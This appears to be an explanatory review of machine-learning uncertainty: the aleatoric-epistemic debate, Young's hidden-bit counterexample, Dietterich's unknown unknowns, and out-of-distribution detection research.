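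For this reason, Young values an observation by how much it reveals about J, minus the part that would be redundant if one already knew the answer to be predicted. If the data cannot distinguish the possible values of J, more of the same data never reduces the epistemic term and can increase it. In a simulation with smooth random curves, the term rose by about a quarter as the data grew from 2 to 32 points.

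Mutual information can still be useful for choosing data despite these results. In the envelope example, the score is high at x = 1, and a learner that may request a label for any input would correctly request one there. The advice fails when a developer responds to the high score by collecting more examples from the usual source. Young criticizes that response, as well as tests, such as Kendall and Gal's, that accept an uncertainty estimate because it falls as the training set grows.

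*Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) proposes a different third category, domain uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues refer to a list of eleven sources of uncertainty in language processing, none of which fits neatly into either usual category. They would keep "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as loose labels but ask researchers to state exactly what they are estimating and for what task.

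### What ensembles report in Young's example

Young also asked whether an ensemble would detect the hidden bit, and found that it depends on how the networks learn. If developers train each network on many simulated copies of the problem, with a new J in each copy, the prediction with the lowest average loss gives each outcome a probability of one half. Every well-trained network converges on that prediction, so the networks agree completely and the ensemble's epistemic estimate is zero.

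Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version of the problem, where the true value is 0.53 bits. The ensemble estimate was 0.33 bits early in training and 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training. The estimate would have been right if half the networks had predicted as if J = 0 and half as if J = 1, but ordinary training removes this difference between the networks.

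The result changes when developers train an ensemble once on a single dataset that many solutions fit. Young proved that when a linear model has more weights than data points, the ensemble's disagreement at a new input depends on the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance between models, although they learn the same thing from the data. Ensembles of 256 such models matched Young's formula with a median error of 1.9 per cent.

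Young acknowledges that practical ensembles fall somewhere between these two extremes, and neither experiment used a large network. The theorems show that disagreement need not track the epistemic term, but they don't show how far apart the two are in a typical deployed system. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) addresses the same gap through measurement. It treats epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of a language model's loss and divides that part by whether an ensemble can access it.

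### Starting from a decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the two-category scheme rather than adding a category to it. They found that researchers use "aleatoric" for at least four quantities, including the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and the entropy that would remain after infinite training. "Epistemic" has at least three meanings. One is uncertainty about a network's weights, which may have little to do with uncertainty about its predictions, because many settings of the weights give the same prediction.

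Their alternative starts with an action a, an unknown outcome z, and a loss that says how bad each action would be for each outcome. Uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that one can achieve given one's beliefs p:

uncertainty(p) = minimum over a of E[loss(a, z)]

The familiar measures of uncertainty follow from particular losses. If the action a is a numerical estimate of z and the loss is the squared error, the expected loss equals the variance of z plus the squared distance between a and the mean of z. Setting a to the mean makes the second term zero, so the lowest expected loss is the variance.

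Now suppose the action is to state a probability for each outcome, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. The expected loss equals the entropy of p plus a penalty for stating probabilities that differ from p. Stating p makes the penalty zero, so the lowest expected loss is the entropy. For someone who believes rain has a probability of 0.8, the uncertainty is 0.16 under the first loss and 0.72 bits under this one.

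Other decisions give other measures of uncertainty. Suppose a missed tumour carries a loss of 50 and an unnecessary biopsy a loss of 1. A doctor who puts the probability of a tumour at 0.1 should order the biopsy, for an expected loss of 0.9. At a probability of 0.5, the biopsy is still the better choice, and the expected loss falls to 0.5. Measured by expected loss, the doctor is less uncertain at 0.5 than at 0.1, because the right action is clearer. This measure suits the decision but departs from the ordinary meaning of "uncertain". It also requires somebody to specify the losses, which Bickford Smith and colleagues concede can be hard.

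Reducibility then becomes a forecast of how much uncertainty will fall after collecting data by a stated policy and learning from them with the method one will actually use. This definition can handle Young's example. With log loss, the expected reduction is zero if the policy collects data at x = 0 and one bit if it collects them at x = 1.

Bickford Smith and colleagues had already warned that mutual information only estimates the reduction in uncertainty that infinite data would bring, and can be badly wrong. In Young's example, the one-bit estimate is about as wrong as it can be if all new data come from x = 0. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that mutual information often works for choosing data because it approximates a short-term reduction in uncertainty about the parameters.

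### The defence of the distinction

Yusuf Sale, Nikita Kotelevskii, Maxim Panov and Eyke Hüllermeier defend the two categories in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). They attribute the problems to limitations of current mathematical frameworks, not to the distinction itself, according to Alamri and colleagues. Sale and colleagues also stress that what counts as epistemic depends on the modelling assumptions, so the chatbot example would not count against their view.

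Sale and Hüllermeier illustrate this relativity in another paper, *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026), with a pendulum released by hand. If the question is about one particular release, the starting angle is fixed but unknown, and a better sensor would reduce the uncertainty. If the question is about releases in general, the angle varies from one to the next, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. They argue that the distinction matters most when a system has to control something, because its own actions can reduce only the epistemic part. *Aleatory and ePistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, an engineering paper, also separates the two but notes that they occur together. Wind, for example, is random, but engineers model its randomness from limited records, and their models improve with more data.

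Alamri and colleagues explain why rival measures of uncertainty exist without declaring any of them wrong. They imagine drawing outcomes from a model's predictions and scoring the true probabilities against them. The expected score splits into a bias, a disagreement between models, and an average entropy. The last two are the usual epistemic and aleatoric terms under log loss, and the variance versions of those terms under squared loss.

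This explains another complaint based on Wimmer and colleagues' axioms, that shifting a set of beliefs without changing its spread should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. If all probabilities between 0.45 and 0.85 are equally plausible, the mutual information is 0.043 bits. If the range shifts to between 0.3 and 0.7, the mutual information falls to 0.039 bits, though the variance between models stays at 0.013. Log loss penalises a given difference in probability more heavily near 0 or 1, so a measure derived from it depends on where the beliefs lie. Alamri and colleagues conclude that accepting the axiom really means choosing a different loss.

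They also show that disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can be labelled epistemic or aleatoric, depending on what the developer will deploy. If the developer will deploy one network chosen at random, the disagreement is epistemic. If the developer will deploy the networks' average, the disagreement becomes part of the average's entropy, which researchers conventionally call aleatoric.

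### Whether the defence answers Young

Alamri and colleagues' method can give the hidden bit either label. With two candidate models, one for each value of J, the bit is epistemic if the developer will deploy one of them and aleatoric if the developer will deploy their equally weighted average. But the choice of deployment doesn't affect which data would reveal J, and the decomposition doesn't specify where new data come from. The method explains how two researchers can reach different labels, but neither could use it to work out that they should collect data at x = 1.

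Sale and colleagues come closer. They describe epistemic uncertainty as reducible in principle, but they also discuss systems in which some of it persists however many measurements one takes. For example, hours of perfect speedometer readings are not enough to determine where a car's journey began, but one satellite fix would be. This example has the same structure as Young's, and Sale and colleagues call such uncertainty epistemic without hesitation.

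Their position is consistent, but only because "in principle" allows data from any source. Young anticipated this reply and accepts that it removes the contradiction. If any data are allowed, the reducible uncertainty in the example is the same uncertainty that mutual information measures. But "epistemic" then no longer implies that more training data will help, and many developers use the word as if it did. The two categories can therefore still describe where uncertainty comes from, but to act on them, a developer also has to specify which data are obtainable. Young's third category and Bickford Smith and colleagues' policy provide that information.

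All of these proposals assume that somebody has included J in the model. According to Sale and colleagues, unknown unknowns are almost by definition beyond the reach of any method that works with a fixed set of hypotheses.

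## The case that the main danger is what the model leaves out

Dietterich's definitions of known and unknown unknowns come from an address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in February 2016. He argued that AI was not yet robust enough to drive cars, assist surgeons, trade shares, run power grids or control weapons. A robust system would have to cope with errors by its human operators, cyberattacks and badly specified goals. For example, a car told to reach the airport "as soon as possible" might injure pedestrians on the way. The system would also have to cope with errors in its model of the world, and with aspects of the world that the model omits.

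Dietterich was most interested in the omissions because they would remain even if engineers solved the other four problems. This is a good reason to expect the danger to last, but it doesn't show that omissions cause the most harm, and the address doesn't compare the harms.

Dietterich argued that no model can be complete, because nobody can list everything that matters. A car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also won't start with a potato in the tail pipe, and the list of such conditions is endless. So is the list of an action's consequences. He also argued that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. As a rough rule, a learned model's error rate is proportional to its complexity divided by the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data.

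The address also divides the history of AI into three periods. From 1958 to 1984, the period of known knowns, researchers worked on theorem proving and games like chess, where a program could be unsure only because it had not finished computing. From about 1980, in the period of known unknowns, they turned to problems like medical diagnosis and assigned probabilities to hidden variables such as diseases. Dietterich believed that a third period, of unknown unknowns, had just begun.

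### Eight ideas

Dietterich collected four ideas for each kind of unknown.

| Unknowns | Idea | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Robust optimisation | Choose the plan that does best when an adversary may alter the model's numbers within a budget |
| Known | Regularisation | Penalise complex models in training, which makes predictions less sensitive to small changes in the data |
| Known | Risk-sensitive objectives | Improve the worst outcomes instead of the average |
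| Known | Robust inference | Reason with probabilities for the model's own parameters, or with whole sets of distributions |
| Unknown | Detecting model failures | Notice that the model does not fit the situation before acting on it |
| Unknown | Causal models | Learn causes, which carry over to new situations better than correlations do |
| Unknown | Portfolios | Combine different methods, so that one may succeed where another fails |
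| Unknown | Expanding the model | Keep adding knowledge, and keep testing it for errors |

The evidence for portfolios came from logic problems. SATzilla, a program that chooses among several solvers, solved 92 per cent of a benchmark set within the time limit, while the best single solver solved 80 per cent. A logic solver can check whether it has found a solution, but Dietterich pointed out that an ensemble of learned models has no such check.

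### Planning for the worst tenth

A plan to protect an endangered species might do well on average but let the species die out a quarter of the time. A risk-sensitive planner therefore maximises the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10 per cent. In Dietterich's illustration, that average was 3.06 under one plan and 3.94 under the plan that maximised it, though the second plan gave up some of the best outcomes.

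This kind of caution also protects against errors in the model. Dietterich cites a proof by Chow and colleagues that the same plan is the best one against an adversary who can multiply the model's probabilities. The altered probabilities must still add up to one, and the product of the multipliers along any course of events must stay within a budget. The budget is one divided by the share of worst outcomes being planned for, so planning for the worst 10 per cent corresponds to a budget of 10.

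For example, if a single step has 100 equally likely outcomes, the adversary does the most harm by multiplying the probability of each of the ten worst outcomes by 10, from 0.01 to 0.1. Those ten probabilities then add up to 1, so every other outcome has a probability of zero, and the expected result is the average of the worst ten.

The example also shows why this idea is limited to known unknowns. The plan allows for a loaded die but not for a marble in the cup, because the model gives the marble a probability of zero, and no multiplier can raise a probability of zero.

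### Screening out unfamiliar inputs

Dietterich's group at Oregon State University had encountered unknown unknowns in its own work. To monitor the health of streams, the group trained a vision system to sort photographs of insects into 54 groups. The system did well on test images of those groups, but real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species. The trained system assigned every possible image to one of the 54 groups, so it was bound to classify a leaf as an insect.

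The researchers first tried rejecting answers with low confidence. When they set the threshold so that the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20 per cent of the familiar insects and accepted the same share of the novel objects. At exactly 20 per cent, a sample with 900 familiar insects and 100 novel objects would produce 180 false alarms and 80 correct ones, and 20 novel objects would still enter the count.

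The alternative was a separate anomaly detector, which scores each input before it reaches the classifier and rejects any that score above a threshold. Dietterich tested this on a dataset of letters, with A and B as the familiar classes and C to Z as the novel ones. The detector was an isolation forest, which gives high scores to inputs that a few random splits can separate from the rest of the data. It did better than a method based on the classifier's own confidence. But to miss fewer than 5 per cent of the novel letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

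### Progress since the address

One difficulty was setting the threshold without labelled examples of novel items. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) set it using a clean set of familiar items, an unlabelled mixed set, and an estimate of how much of the mixed set is novel. Suppose that 10 per cent of the mixed set is novel, and that 96 per cent of the clean set and 87 per cent of the mixed set score below some threshold. Familiar items account for 0.9 × 96 = 86.4 of the 87 percentage points. The remaining 0.6 must be novel items. That is 6 per cent of all the novel items, so the threshold flags the other 94 per cent.

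With enough data, the method guarantees a chosen detection rate however poor the detector is, although a poor detector raises more false alarms. The guarantee holds if the share of novel items is overestimated, but not if it is underestimated. It also needs far more data when novel items are rare. By the paper's formula, a 95 per cent chance of coming within five percentage points of the target takes about 315,000 items in each set if one in ten is novel, and about 35 million if one in a hundred is.

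The anomaly detectors did not transfer well to deep networks. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, reports a test in which a network learned 80 classes of small photographs and had to flag images from 20 others. The measure was the chance that a novel image gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. An isolation forest applied to the network's internal features scored 0.51, a nearest-neighbour method scored 0.44, and the entropy of the network's predictions scored 0.68. The best score, 0.72, came from the largest logit, the network's raw score for its top-ranked class before conversion to probabilities. This method scored between 0.73 and 0.91 across later tests.

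Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, explain these results by arguing that networks detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. In one of their networks, images from familiar classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images from novel classes activated only six. Novel images therefore lay near the centre of the feature space, where outlier detection will miss them. They also blurred the objects in photographs and recorded which features weakened, to check that the missing features belonged to the object and not its background. Features that respond to familiar objects explained nearly all the variation in novelty scores across 857 novel images.

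If the hypothesis is right, a network will accept an elephant with wings, because the head and legs are familiar and nothing in the network responds to the wings. It may also reject an ordinary elephant that is half hidden. *COSTARR* (2025) accepts this hypothesis and tries to recover the lost information by combining the features from before and after the classifier's weights suppress some of them. Networks also tend to confuse novel classes with familiar ones that closely resemble them, and to do so with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

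Foundation models, which developers train on as much data as they can find, have affected this problem more than any new detector has. By 2024, Dietterich considered the world such a model represents nearly identical to the world its designers know. A one-wheeled electric board would still be novel to the model, but the model should have features that distinguish the board from everything else. This weakens the 2016 argument that a fuller model needs too much data. The other argument still holds, because the designers' knowledge is also incomplete.

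### Whether high epistemic uncertainty reveals an unknown unknown

The argument for using epistemic uncertainty as a warning is that candidate models have to agree where there are data but can differ elsewhere. Some evidence supports this, as Kendall and Gal's epistemic estimate rose on indoor scenes, and Kirsch's ensembles usually gave higher scores to pictures of clothing than to digits. Such tests are easy to run, but in lecture slides Dietterich (2021) objected that they rarely correspond to real use, since a system that reads postal codes is unlikely to receive a picture of a shirt. New categories of the expected kind of object, such as another species of insect, matter more in practice.

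Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject the whole approach. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an input, which is a different question from whether the input belongs to a known class at all. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. A detector that measured distance in those features scored 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training other networks on the same three classes would not require them to learn the difference either, so every network in an ensemble could easily label a dog as a cat.

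Larger networks have this problem too. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. Using the usual uncertainty scores, the classifiers also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 90 per cent of examples from two other datasets. However, one of those datasets uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples may be correct.

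Some of the evidence concerns only total uncertainty. Classifiers give uncertain predictions for familiar photographs that show several objects, but a perfect epistemic estimate would not confuse that ambiguity with novelty. The argument against epistemic uncertainty itself is that it disappears with unlimited familiar data, while unfamiliar inputs remain. In a small test with three classes, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew, approaching the performance of a single model with no epistemic estimate. Dietterich's team had seen something similar years earlier. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, more training data made a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) very confident that novel items belonged to known classes.

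Young's hidden bit is a counterexample, because its epistemic uncertainty never falls, however much familiar data is added. Li and colleagues used a linear layer on fixed features, and enough data can determine such a simple model's predictions everywhere. With a richer set of candidate models, an exact calculation could keep epistemic uncertainty high on unfamiliar inputs. But developers rely on ensembles, and Young found that ordinary training can remove the disagreement between their members. Low epistemic uncertainty is therefore not a reason to trust an input, although high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to suspect that the input is unfamiliar.

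Scaling up helps, but slowly. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using a network's features. They gave it examples of both, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect score. They call this shortfall irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might have done better with the same features.

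### Uncertainty about the domain

If disagreement between models is an unreliable sign of novelty, one can try to measure novelty directly. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando propose to do so by adding domain uncertainty to the aleatoric and epistemic kinds. With D for the training data, they model inputs and outcomes together:

p(x, y|D) = p(x|D) · p(y|x, D)

The first factor is the probability of the input itself, and the second is the usual prediction. When a digit classifier is given an image of a cat, its prediction may be confident, but p(x|D) should be very small.

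A third source of this kind has a partial precedent in "distributional uncertainty". Kriesten (2025), in slides for a physics meeting, credits the term to Malinin and Gales and treats it as a part of epistemic uncertainty. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) defines it as uncertainty caused by a change in the distribution of the inputs.

Li and colleagues object that an improbable input is not the same as a novel one. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs 1 and −1 are equally probable under the familiar curve, but 1 is just as probable under the novel curve, while −1 is about 55 times less probable there. A detector that uses the correct familiar curve ranks a novel input as stranger than a familiar one 86 per cent of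 the time. Moving the detector's curve far to the left raises the figure to 92 per cent, even though the curve then fits the familiar inputs badly.

Building the better detector requires knowing which side the novel inputs will come from, and nobody knows that for a real unknown unknown. A detector based on p(x|D) alone in effect assumes that novel inputs are equally likely everywhere. This is a reasonable default, but its meaning depends on how one describes the inputs. For instance, values spaced evenly in a pixel's brightness are not spaced evenly in the logarithm of that brightness. Domain uncertainty therefore rests on an assumption about the unknown, though this doesn't make it useless.

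### Whether a measured unknown is still unknown

Dietterich defines a known unknown as an unknown that the system represents and can reason about. An insect classifier with an anomaly detector represents the possibility that an object belongs to none of its 54 groups, which makes that possibility a known unknown, and the system can call for a person. The model still does not represent what the object is, and it cannot distinguish a leaf from a new species.

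The researchers knew about the leaf, but their system did not model it. Dietterich now distinguishes between what a system models, what its designers know, and what is possible. Designers can collect examples of things they know about and use them to train a "none of these" class. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that had to tell keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network correctly placed bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

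Liu and colleagues' guarantee has a similar limit, because it assumes that future novel items will come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. If a new species enters the stream after the researchers set the threshold, the guaranteed detection rate no longer applies. In each case, the researchers have turned part of the unknown into a known unknown, and their measurements cover only that part.

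Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando argue that the joint distribution captures all sources of uncertainty, but it can do so only for the inputs and outcomes the designers included. Even with a perfect p(x|D), the digit classifier in the cat example could not assign any probability to "neither".

Some dangers involve no unfamiliar input. Dietterich describes an automated car that must stay two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, and the car records that it kept the required distance. The images and the measured distance may both be normal, in which case an anomaly detector would have nothing to flag. The model has no way to represent what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich would like AI systems to detect such near misses, but wrote in 2024 that people still did all the work of noticing surprises and compensating for them.
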